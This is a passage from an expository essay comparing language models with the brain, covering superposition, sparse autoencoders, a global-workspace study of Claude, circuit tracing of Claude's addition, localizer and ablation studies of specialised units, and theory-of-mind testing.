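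People do something similar in memory experiments. When people hear the list "lamp, tiger, spoon, cloud" and can recall it in any order, those who have just recalled "tiger" are more likely to say "spoon" next than "lamp". The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a standard theory of such results, explains this with a slowly changing mental context. In this model, each word is stored with its context, and recalling the word brings back that context, which then cues the neighbouring words.

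Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found attention heads with biases like those in this theory, often in the middle and late layers of language models. Ablating the heads suggested that the models rely on them to learn from their prompts. Li and colleagues describe the resemblance as both mechanistic and behavioural. But the human mechanism comes from a theory of how people behave, not from a circuit traced in the brain. The link between transformers and the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine has the same weakness.

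### When features outnumber units

Each comparison so far has involved a unit or head with a recognisable function. Most units are harder to interpret, and one explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

Two units can store three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
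|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Train | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's own pair of numbers and adds the products. If only a cat is present, the result is 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the others. A rectified unit turns the negative results into zero, so the layer recovers the right answer. If a cat and a train are both present, each scores only 0.5, and if all three are present, the activations cancel out and the network represents none of them. The scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together, which is true of most things a language model has to represent, since few sentences mention, for example, both volcanoes and tax law.

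Neither unit in this example means "train", so a researcher studying one unit at a time would miss the feature. Comparing two networks unit by unit could also miss features they share. If a second network had the same three directions rotated by 45 degrees, a later layer could still recover exactly the same features. But the second network's first unit would give 0.71 for "cat", −0.97 for "train" and 0.26 for "rain", which matches neither of the original units. A regression would correct for the rotation, but it would no longer show how the features are arranged.

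Many neurons also lack a single clear meaning. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex during a memory task, and found neurons that responded to combinations, such as a certain object in a certain position during a certain version of the task. This mixed selectivity, as neuroscientists call it, makes single neurons as hard to interpret as the units in the table, but it seems to serve a different purpose from superposition. Superposition fits many features into few units, with some confusion between them, whereas this kind of mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over many neurons so that a simple readout can pick out any combination. Mixed responses in both systems are therefore no evidence that they share a coding scheme.

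Single units are still informative in some cases. Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues reported in 2024 that the responses of individual units align better across brains, and between brains and trained networks, than they would if the axes of each system's representation were rotated arbitrarily. Comparisons that take this alignment into account also distinguish rival models better than those that ignore it.

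### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It minimises

‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where x is the list of activations, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the amount of that direction, which can't be negative. The second term penalises the use of many directions at once. Given enough examples from the two units above, a sparse autoencoder could find the three directions for cats, trains and rain. In large language models, researchers have used the method to find features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and emotional states such as desperation.

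The brain is harder to analyse this way. A company can collect billions of activations from a language model, while even a large fMRI study covers only tens of thousands of pictures, and its voxels are coarse. Ziming Mao and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2025 by training the autoencoders on a vision network, then looking for voxels that responded to the same photographs as each feature. But with so many features and voxels, some pairs will match well by chance.

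In 2022 Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Nancy Kanwisher used a related method to break down people's fMRI responses to thousands of photographs into a few components. They recovered the visual cortex's known preferences for faces, places, bodies and written words, and discovered one for food. The method can therefore find real features in the brain, although these are far broader than the millions of features researchers extract from language models.

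The dictionaries also vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same activations, but with different random starting weights, shared only a minority of their features. If two analyses of one network differ this much, a match between one of them and the brain is hard to interpret.

### A global workspace in Claude

All these comparisons concern particular features. A more ambitious study looked at how a model shares information between its parts.

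Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a workspace that all the processors can read. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that neurons with long-range connections form this workspace, and that these neurons are densest in areas such as the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

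Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for a counterpart in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by looking for representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations in that layer at word t, and h(final, t′) is the list in the last layer at the same word or a later one. J measures how a small change in the layer would affect what the model outputs now or later. The average covers 1,000 texts, so it removes effects that depend on one particular text. From J, the researchers obtained one direction for each word, or piece of a word, in the model's vocabulary. They call the combinations of a few such directions the "J-space". It accounts for less than 10% of the variation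 in any layer's activations.

They chose these directions for their link to the model's output, so it isn't surprising that the directions help to determine what Claude reports. The more interesting result is that the same directions also do other jobs that the theory assigns to the workspace:

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to pick a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" in its activations | The model answers "rugby" |
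| Control | Tell the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the J-space |
| Reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6; similar swaps worked in 70% of trials |
| Flexible use | Swap one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question | The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap |
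| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after the model has read a Spanish passage | The model names the language as French but continues the passage in Spanish |

These results come from interventions rather than correlations, and a control experiment showed that the J-space affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside.

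Gurnee and colleagues also found three structural signs of a workspace:

- The J-space carries abstract content only in a middle band of layers, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model.
- Its capacity is limited. About 25 directions are active at once, but many of them are facets of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.
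- Other parts of the model read it widely. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplifies these directions about ten times as much as random ones, and a small set of attention heads carries them from word to word. Switching off these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially implanted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

The theory also predicts "ignition", an all-or-none jump as information enters the workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) pointed out that the Anthropic team had not fully demonstrated this. A later experiment gave the model blends of the codes for two countries, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the blend. From about the start of the middle band, it settled on one country or the other. This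 resembles ignition, but Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether it matches the sharp competition seen in the brain.

Other parts of the theory have no clear counterpart in the model. The researchers didn't show that the rest of the model consists of separate, specialised processors, which a workspace is supposed to connect. Nor did they find what determines whether a representation enters the J-space. The brain's workspace keeps information active through a kind of feedback loop that transformers lack. The J-space also shares its units with the rest of the model, while the theory predicts dedicated neurons. Dehaene and Naccache note hints of overlapping codes in recent recordings from the brain's prefrontal cortex, but they still think dedicated cells are likely.

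The study includes no brain recordings. It tests whether a model fits a theory of the brain, and neuroscientists disagree about the theory. The company that built the model also carried out the study, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

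Dehaene and Naccache suggest giving models tests designed for people. In one, a person learns that one event predicts another. People can learn this without awareness if the events overlap, but seem to need awareness if a second or two separates them. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and other words can come between them. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space contents harms Claude's predictions when the gap is longer, but not when the two words are adjacent. If these results are confirmed, they would be better evidence than the general likeness, because the theory's supporters proposed the test based on results in people and animals.

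So far, the study supports a resemblance between Claude and the brain in how information becomes available for many uses. This bears on the role a representation plays in the whole system, which encoding models can't test. But the study doesn't show that any part of Claude works like a particular brain region, as Cannell's claim requires.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Tracing a circuit can also reveal a difference that behaviour hides. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model does two things in parallel:

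1. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, somewhere in the low nineties.
2. Another pathway works out the last digit. It contains features that act like entries in a memorised table, and one of them responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which gives a 5.
3. Later features combine the two results. Any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate and a last digit are enough to give 95.

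When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Dehaene and Naccache observe that this description had little to do with what the model had done. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and, separately, learned to add by predicting the answers to sums.

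As with the two pocket calculators, someone who compared only the outputs would miss the difference in mechanism.

Memorised digit sums and rough estimates both have counterparts in human arithmetic, though. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 = 15 rather than working it out. People also have a separate sense of rough quantity. In 1991 Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient with brain damage who couldn't spot a slightly wrong answer to a simple sum but readily rejected one that was far off.

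People probably don't combine a rough estimate with a last digit the way Claude does when adding. Their sense of quantity is too coarse, because it often confuses amounts that differ by 10% or so. It couldn't reliably tell 95 from 85, which also ends in 5. People may use a rough estimate to check an answer, but there is no good evidence that they normally find the exact sum by combining an estimate with a last digit.

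On longer problems, Claude looks more like a person. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The model therefore seems to work through separate operations in order, even if it does several things at once within a single addition. (The two studies used different models, so it isn't certain that Opus adds the way Haiku does.)

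People can also misdescribe how they did a sum. Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found in 2001 that people's accounts of how they did simple sums changed with the instructions they received. Dehaene and Naccache write that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking. A person who carries the 1 can usually describe doing so, but can't explain how the answer to 6 + 9 came to mind. All of Claude's addition seems closer to that automatic process, even though Claude describes carrying the 1.

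## Does a single network divide into specialised parts as the brain does?

A language model can do sums, translate French and follow a detective story, tasks for which people use several brain networks. It may therefore be more like a collection of brain modules than like the "linguistic cortex" to which Cannell compared GPT-3.

A network that divides as the brain does might have a separate part for each kind of task. Researchers could then compare its language part with the brain's language network, and its arithmetic part with the brain regions people use for arithmetic. Alternatively, the same units might handle every task. The model would then behave like several brain modules, and perhaps represent the same information, but no part of it would correspond to any one of them.

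### How neuroscientists show specialisation

Researchers usually start by looking for brain regions that respond selectively. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. The language network is another example, and it responds whether a person is listening, reading, speaking or writing (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024, *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*). But a region can respond during a task without being needed for it, so researchers also look at which abilities people lose when a region is damaged.

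Severe aphasia is an example of selective loss because it can spare arithmetic and chess. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that it can also spare reasoning about other minds.

A selective loss can still mislead if one task is harder than the other. Suppose a stroke patient can name 95% of everyday objects but only 50% of familiar faces. The stroke may have destroyed a region for faces, or it may have mildly damaged a general-purpose recogniser. Faces all have the same parts in the same places, so they may be harder to tell apart, and mild damage would then affect them first. A patient with the opposite problem makes the second explanation much less likely. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man who had great trouble recognising objects but recognised faces normally. Neuroscientists call this pair of opposite deficits a double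 dissociation, and it is some of their best evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

Some researchers dispute the case for a separate language network in the brain. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention critics who think it relies too heavily on fMRI, and others who doubt that the form of language can be separated from its use.

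### Finding language units in a model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the brain's language localizer to language models:

1. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words.
2. They recorded the activation of every unit at the output of every layer. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all.
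3. For each unit, they calculated how reliably it responded more strongly to sentences.
4. They ranked the units and kept those at the top, usually the top 1% or fewer.

The third step uses a t-value,

t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average responses to sentences and non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A unit that averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, has a t-value of about 5.5. If the standard deviations were 5, the same difference would give a t-value of only 1.1.

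The researchers mapped language-selective units in 18 models and tested the effect of ablating them in 10. They set the units' activations to zero and compared the damage with that from ablating random units. The scores below, for four of the models, are averages over two tests of grammar and one of broader language understanding:

| Model | Intact | Without the top 0.125% of language units | Without the top 1% | Without a random 1% |
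|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |

On one of the grammar tests, where guessing would score 50%, Phi-3.5 Mini's score fell from 81% to 54% without the top 1% of its units. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" even after losing a random 1% of its units, but without its language units it repeated the word "fool".

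The units also responded to new material much as the brain's language network does. They responded more strongly to sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic, computer code or "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the main words with invented ones. Because the researchers had chosen the units for preferring sentences to non-words, the results for the other materials are more informative than that preference.

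The evidence from brain recordings is weaker. When the researchers used very few units, language units predicted activity in the language network better than random ones. With 0.03% of the units, which would be 41 in Llama 3 8B, the difference was significant in both sets of recordings, but with 1% it was significant in neither. Information that predicts the language network therefore seems to be spread widely through the model, so a large enough random sample will include it.

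### Are these units specialised for language?

These experiments show selective response and a causal role in language, but not selective loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words. Researchers can test a person with aphasia using sums in symbols or a chessboard, but every task reaches a language model through the same stream of tokens. Destroying the units that process those tokens is a bit like blinding someone and then testing them on written arithmetic, since their failure would not show which part of the brain does sums.

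Hanna and colleagues also object to setting activations to zero. Units are seldom at zero in normal use, so zeroing them puts the model in a state that did not occur in training and can harm it whatever the units do. They add that a few units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even small errors in these units can be disastrous. The localizer may have selected such units rather than a language network.

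Large activations alone wouldn't get a unit selected, because multiplying all its activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. But units with large activations could still be selected if their activity differed reliably between sentences and non-words. Gemma 2B also lost nine points after random units were ablated, which suggests that some units matter to almost everything the model does. A better control would ablate units whose activations are equally large but no higher for sentences than for non-words.

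*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) has a similar gap. It identified 5,228 neurons tied to grammatical categories, about 1% of the neurons in a model. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when random neurons were disabled. These neurons matter for choosing words, but the comparison doesn't show that other abilities survive without them.

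Localizers have been less successful for abilities other than language. The multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal brain regions that become more active as a task gets more difficult, whether it involves numbers, shapes or words. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a counterpart in models by comparing their responses to hard and easy sums. Only three of the ten models showed the expected pattern, in which ablating the selected units reduced performance more on harder maths problems.

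Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up in 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the units identified by the maths localizer harmed maths performance no more than ablating random ones. On one maths test, removing the *least* active units did significantly more damage. Ablating the maths units even harmed performance on theory-of-mind questions more than ablating the units from a theory-of-mind localizer. The maths localizer used only addition and subtraction, so a broader set of problems might work better. Still, the result counts against the idea that large models contain a ready-made copy of each brain network.

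### Do different language tasks share a circuit?

Hanna and colleagues traced circuits instead of zeroing units. They compared five tasks that test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of what is in a box. If models are organised like the brain, the formal tasks should share one circuit, separate from the circuits for the other tasks.

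To study verb agreement, the researchers gave a model "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and an altered version, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They estimated how much each connection within the model contributed to choosing the right verb. The circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried signals from the altered sentence. On average, it contained 0.71% of the model's connections.

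They repeated this for all ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then measured the overlap between circuits as the number of connections two circuits shared divided by the number of different connections in the two combined. The median overlap between a formal circuit and a non-formal one was 0.11, about what two circuits of 1,000 connections would have if they shared 200. The overlap between two formal circuits was only slightly higher, at 0.15. The models seemed to have many small circuits for language rather than a single language network. Much of the overlap came from a set of connections, running through every layer, that all ten tasks used.

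A second measure gave more support for a division. The researchers ran each task using only the circuit for another task, and calculated

(score with the circuit − score with everything altered) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything altered).

A score of 1 means the borrowed circuit does the task as well as the whole model, and 0 means it contributes nothing. The median score was 0.11 when researchers used a circuit from one formal task on another, and 0.14 when both tasks were non-formal. Between a formal and a non-formal task, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which type the circuit came from. All the formal tasks also fell together when the researchers grouped the tasks automatically. The two types separated more clearly when the researchers traced individual neurons instead of connections.

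So the division between the form of language and its other uses is partial. Even among the formal tasks, the circuit for one task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

The contrast with the brain may be smaller than it looks, because two grammatical tasks could use different neurons and still activate the same voxels. If researchers could trace connections in the human language network, they might find many small circuits there too. However, Hanna and colleagues found similar overlaps when they compared whole components of the models instead of connections, though a transformer component, unlike a voxel, isn't a patch of neighbouring cells.

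Some closely related grammatical tasks do appear to share units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a localizer that contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found common units for several kinds of agreement. This is compatible with the circuit results, because Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks were more varied and included knowing that a rose is a type of flower.

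### Faces and objects in vision networks

Vision provides a better example of specialisation that arises in training. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained one network both to tell people's faces apart and to sort objects into categories. Nothing in its design reserved units for either task. They then disabled the filters that mattered most for faces and, separately, those that mattered most for objects. Disabling either set mainly harmed the matching task, particularly when the filters were in the later layers.

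This is a double dissociation, which the language studies lack. It also suggests why brains might have a face area. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects, so the two tasks seem to need different features. A network that has to do both may do better by processing them partly separately. Dobs and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, with other categories. But they chose the two tasks and trained the network on labelled examples of both. The result shows that a network can develop specialised parts when its training includes sufficiently different tasks, not that every large network will do so.

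Two systems can also each have a part for faces, yet those parts may respond differently. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, used a standard brain localizer to search 35 vision networks for units that preferred faces, scenes, bodies or words. All the trained networks had such units, and the untrained ones did not. They then compared these units with nine category-selective brain regions in eight people who had viewed the same 515 images.

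| Comparison | Median correlation of overall responses | Median correlation of response patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain with another's | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Network with brain | 0.56 | 0.21 |

No network matched a person's brain as well as other people's brains did. The networks also differed from brains in systematic ways. The human face area responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, but the networks' face units did not. In the brain, a region that responds most to scenes responds less when there are people in the picture, and clothing has little effect on a region that responds most to bodies. The networks did not reproduce these patterns either.

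Removing the category-selective units showed that they were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the matching brain regions. The other units must therefore carry much of the same information, as in the language models. These results come from a conference abstract, so the details need a fuller report, but the results are a good reason not to equate a unit that passes a face localizer with the brain's face area.

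### Turning one model into six experts

Most brain comparisons use the same version of a model to predict activity in every region. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering a model towards one kind of thinking improves its match with the brain regions that specialise in that kind of thinking.

The researchers made six "experts" from each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4, for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They did this both by prompting the models, for example to focus on emotions, intentions and relationships, and by fine-tuning them, which meant training a small set of added weights on text about the subject. The fine-tuned experts became 22% to 40% better, on average, at predicting text from their own domain. The prompted experts used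 more words from their domains when they continued a story.

The brain data came from three existing fMRI datasets, recorded from three people listening to many stories, 49 listening to *The Little Prince*, and ten reading short passages. For the stories, the researchers used an automated survey of published brain scans to pick a region for each domain. For the passages, they used five known brain networks and left out the numerical expert, which had no matching network.

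The researchers fitted a separate encoding model for each of the six experts. For each brain region, they ranked the experts by how much better each predicted that region than the rest of the cortex. Their score, displacement, is the matching experts' average rank subtracted from 3.5, the average expected from random ranking. For example, if the matching experts came 2nd, 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 3rd in their own regions, their average rank would be 2.5 and the displacement would be 1.0. The highest possible score is 2.5, when every matching expert ranks first.

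The matching experts ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of three models, two methods and three datasets. Twelve of these results were statistically significant, and ten remained so after correction for the number of tests. The pattern was clearest with a prompted Llama 3 and the three people who had listened to many stories, where each region's matching expert ranked first or second.

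The effects were tiny, however. These are the averages over all 62 people:

| Model | Method | Displacement | Advantage of the matching expert, in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompting | 0.49 | 0.0014 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompting | 0.17 | 0.0007 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.0008 |
| Phi-4 | Prompting | 0.26 | 0.0007 |
| Phi-4 | Fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.0008 |

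Across the 18 combinations, the advantage ranged from about 0.0002 to 0.0065. An advantage of 0.001 would raise a correlation from 0.300 to 0.301. Ranking the experts doesn't show how small these differences are, since an expert can come first by a tiny margin. The six experts' maps of how well they predicted each part of the brain were almost identical, with a typical correlation of about 0.98.

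The researchers also tried several layers for each combination and, for fine-tuning, several sizes of added weights, then reported the best setting. To measure how much this selection raised the scores, they shuffled the labels on the experts and repeated the search. The shuffled experts reached an average displacement of 0.31, compared with 0.55 for the real ones. More than half of the average score could therefore come from picking the best setting, which makes "18 out of 18" weaker evidence than it sounds. But the gap between the real and shuffled experts was highly significant (p = 0.0002), and 66 of 90 results were still positive without any selection.

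The controls make it unlikely that just any change to a model would have the same effect. Some control prompts asked for expertise in subjects such as typewriter restoration. Some control models were trained to write in pirate English or alternating capitals. This changed their match with the brain nearly four times as much as the cognitive training did, but not in the predicted regions. A bare list of words from each domain did worse than the full instruction in seven of nine comparisons. The list did slightly better in the other two, both with Qwen, so vocabulary may explain part of the effect.

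Specialisation hardly changed how well the models predicted activity across the whole brain. In the 49 people who had heard *The Little Prince*, turning Llama into experts raised its accuracy by 0.1% with prompting and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither increase was significant.

The social expert was one of the more consistent experts. Averaged over the story datasets and the three models, its displacement in its own region was 1.17 with one method and 0.94 with the other, so it typically ranked between second and third out of six. The spatial expert beat chance on average only with prompting. However, the social region is broader than the theory-of-mind network, because the survey terms that defined it included "face" as well as "social interaction" and "theory of mind".

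Sourati and colleagues argue that a prompt can only bring out what the model has already learned, because it changes none of the weights. If they are right, a language model contains some information relevant to several brain systems, most of them outside the language network. That is a reason to compare the model with a collection of brain modules rather than with one, but it doesn't show that the model is divided into matching parts. The brain runs all these systems at once while a person listens to a story, whereas the researchers had to run the whole model separately for each expert, and they didn't check whether different experts relied on different units.

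### Building the divisions in

Developers can also deliberately build brain-like parts into a model. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues introduced Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, which splits the layers of an existing language model into four modules, modelled on the brain's networks for language, demanding reasoning, social thought and knowledge of the wider world. They first trained each module on examples suited to its role, then trained a router to choose a module for each token. Removing a module harmed the abilities it was meant to support. The intact model did about as well as comparable ordinary models, or better.

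This shows that a network with brain-like divisions can perform well. But it can't show that networks develop these divisions on their own, since the researchers decided how many modules there would be, what each would do and which examples would train it. Finding a social module afterwards mainly confirms that the training worked. Cannell's claim is about what ordinary training produces, so testing it requires networks whose designers didn't specify the divisions in advance.

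Topographic language models, which arrange their units on a sheet as topographic vision networks do, are a less clear-cut case. In 2025, Neil Rathi, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues presented TopoLM, which is trained both to predict the next word and to give neighbouring units similar responses. It developed clusters that responded more strongly to nouns or to verbs, similar to those reported in the human cortex. The researchers had built in the tendency to form clusters but hadn't specified what the clusters would respond to, so only the selectivity for nouns or verbs is evidence of convergence.

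Many large language models are built with separate modules, none of which is assigned a subject. In Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, each layer has eight "experts", and a router learns to send each token to two of them. Its developers looked for specialisation and found no obvious division by topic. The router sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to much the same experts, and its choices seemed to depend more on syntax than on subject.

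## Do networks have a counterpart of the brain's circuits for modelling other people?

Cannell expects that an AI that has to predict other agents will develop models of their beliefs and goals. Testing this means comparing artificial networks with the brain's theory-of-mind network, rather than with the visual cortex or the language network.

### The theory-of-mind network

Neuroscientists locate the theory-of-mind network by contrasting two kinds of short story. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* (Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues, 2013) gives a closely matched pair. In the false-belief story, Julia sees an ice cream van drive to the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, and the reader has to say where she will look for it. In the false-photograph story, Julia photographs the van by the pond, the van then moves to the market place,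 and the reader has to say where it is in the picture.

Both stories require the reader to ignore where the van really is and report an outdated version of events, but only the first requires thinking about what somebody believes. So if a voxel responds more strongly to the first story, the difference is unlikely to come from reading, memory or logic.

Schurz and colleagues analysed 25 false-belief studies with 419 participants in total. Fifteen of the studies used photographs as the control. Such studies consistently find activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, the tips of the temporal lobes, and the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. Another meta-analysis, *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, found much the same regions.

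These regions do different jobs. The medial prefrontal cortex responds as strongly to stories about a person's looks or bodily sensations as to stories about their thoughts, so it seems to handle information about people in general. The right temporoparietal junction responds most to thoughts. The left one responds as strongly to stories about a signpost that children have turned the wrong way as it does to stories about thoughts. A signpost has no mind, but like a belief it can be wrong about the present, whereas an old photograph is still right about the moment it shows. The left temporoparietal junction may therefore handle conflicting accounts of any kind. A language model could likewise learn a general way of keeping conflicting accounts apart and use it to answer questions about beliefs.

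Some of these regions also seem to become active when people track someone else's belief without being told to. *Are All Beliefs Equal?* (Kovács, Kühn and colleagues, 2014) found this in the right temporoparietal junction and medial prefrontal cortex. Psychologists still disagree about how far adults track others' beliefs automatically.

### Neurons that track another person's belief

fMRI is too coarse to show whether any single neuron represents what another person believes. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded individual neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 people who were awake during brain surgery. The participants heard short stories and answered questions about them. In one story, the participant and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the participant moves the jar to a cupboard. The question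 is where Tom thinks the jar is. In the control story, the participant and Tom photograph the jar before it is moved, and the question is where the jar is in the picture.

Of 212 neurons, 42 responded differently to questions about beliefs and questions about physical facts, and 49 distinguished true beliefs from false ones. At the statistical threshold that the researchers used, only about five neurons would have passed each test by chance. The researchers then used the neurons that distinguished true beliefs from false ones for several further tests:

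| What the researchers tried to read from the neurons | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Whether Tom's belief is true or false | 78% |
| The same, but Tom's belief is true because he watched the move through a window | 77% |
| Whether a physical record, such as a photograph, is still accurate | 50% |
| Whether the participant's own imagined belief is true or false | 49% |

In the ordinary true-belief stories, the jar stays where it is, so a neuron could appear to track Tom's belief just by responding to whether the jar has moved. The version in which Tom watches through the window rules this out, because the jar moves in both stories and only his knowledge differs. The last row comes from 112 more neurons in four other participants. Many of these neurons carried information about the participants' own imagined beliefs, but most of those did not track other people's beliefs.

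When the researchers used this activity to tell true beliefs from false ones, they were 72% accurate on questions that participants answered correctly, but only 56% accurate on those they got wrong. This is better evidence that the neurons contribute to the answer than selectivity alone, although the researchers didn't test this by switching the neurons off.

The team later reconstructed its recording sites and found that they were further back and more to the side than it had thought, near or outside the areas that fMRI studies identify as selective for theory of mind. The neurons seem to track beliefs, but they may not belong to the theory-of-mind network that those studies identify.

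### How language models do on theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists have tested children with false-belief stories since the 1980s, and AI researchers now give the stories to language models. In 2024 Michal Kosinski published one of the best-known tests, with 40 tasks in eight versions each. Some versions describe a false belief, and others change a detail so that the character knows the truth. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while older models solved few or none.

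The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. It did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising when someone had unknowingly said something hurtful. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could often work out what the speaker didn't know but was reluctant to commit to an answer. The model therefore behaves differently from people, even if its overall score is similar to theirs.

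Small changes to the stories can also cause mistakes. In a common test, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. The model seemed to have learned what usually happens in this type of story rather than how seeing leads to knowing.

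Some small models from 2024 have the same problem. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 68.5% of the stories in which a misleading label gave someone a false belief. It answered correctly in only 40.5% of the stories in which the container was open and the person could see what was inside, although these are easier for human readers.

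How well a model does also depends on what it has to infer. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, give scores for older models on BigToM, a set of short stories about everyday situations. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The table shows how often models got both versions right:

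| Model | Belief, from what Noor saw | Next action, from what she saw | Belief, from what she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 79% | 40% |
| Claude 2 | 68% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 17% | 18% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

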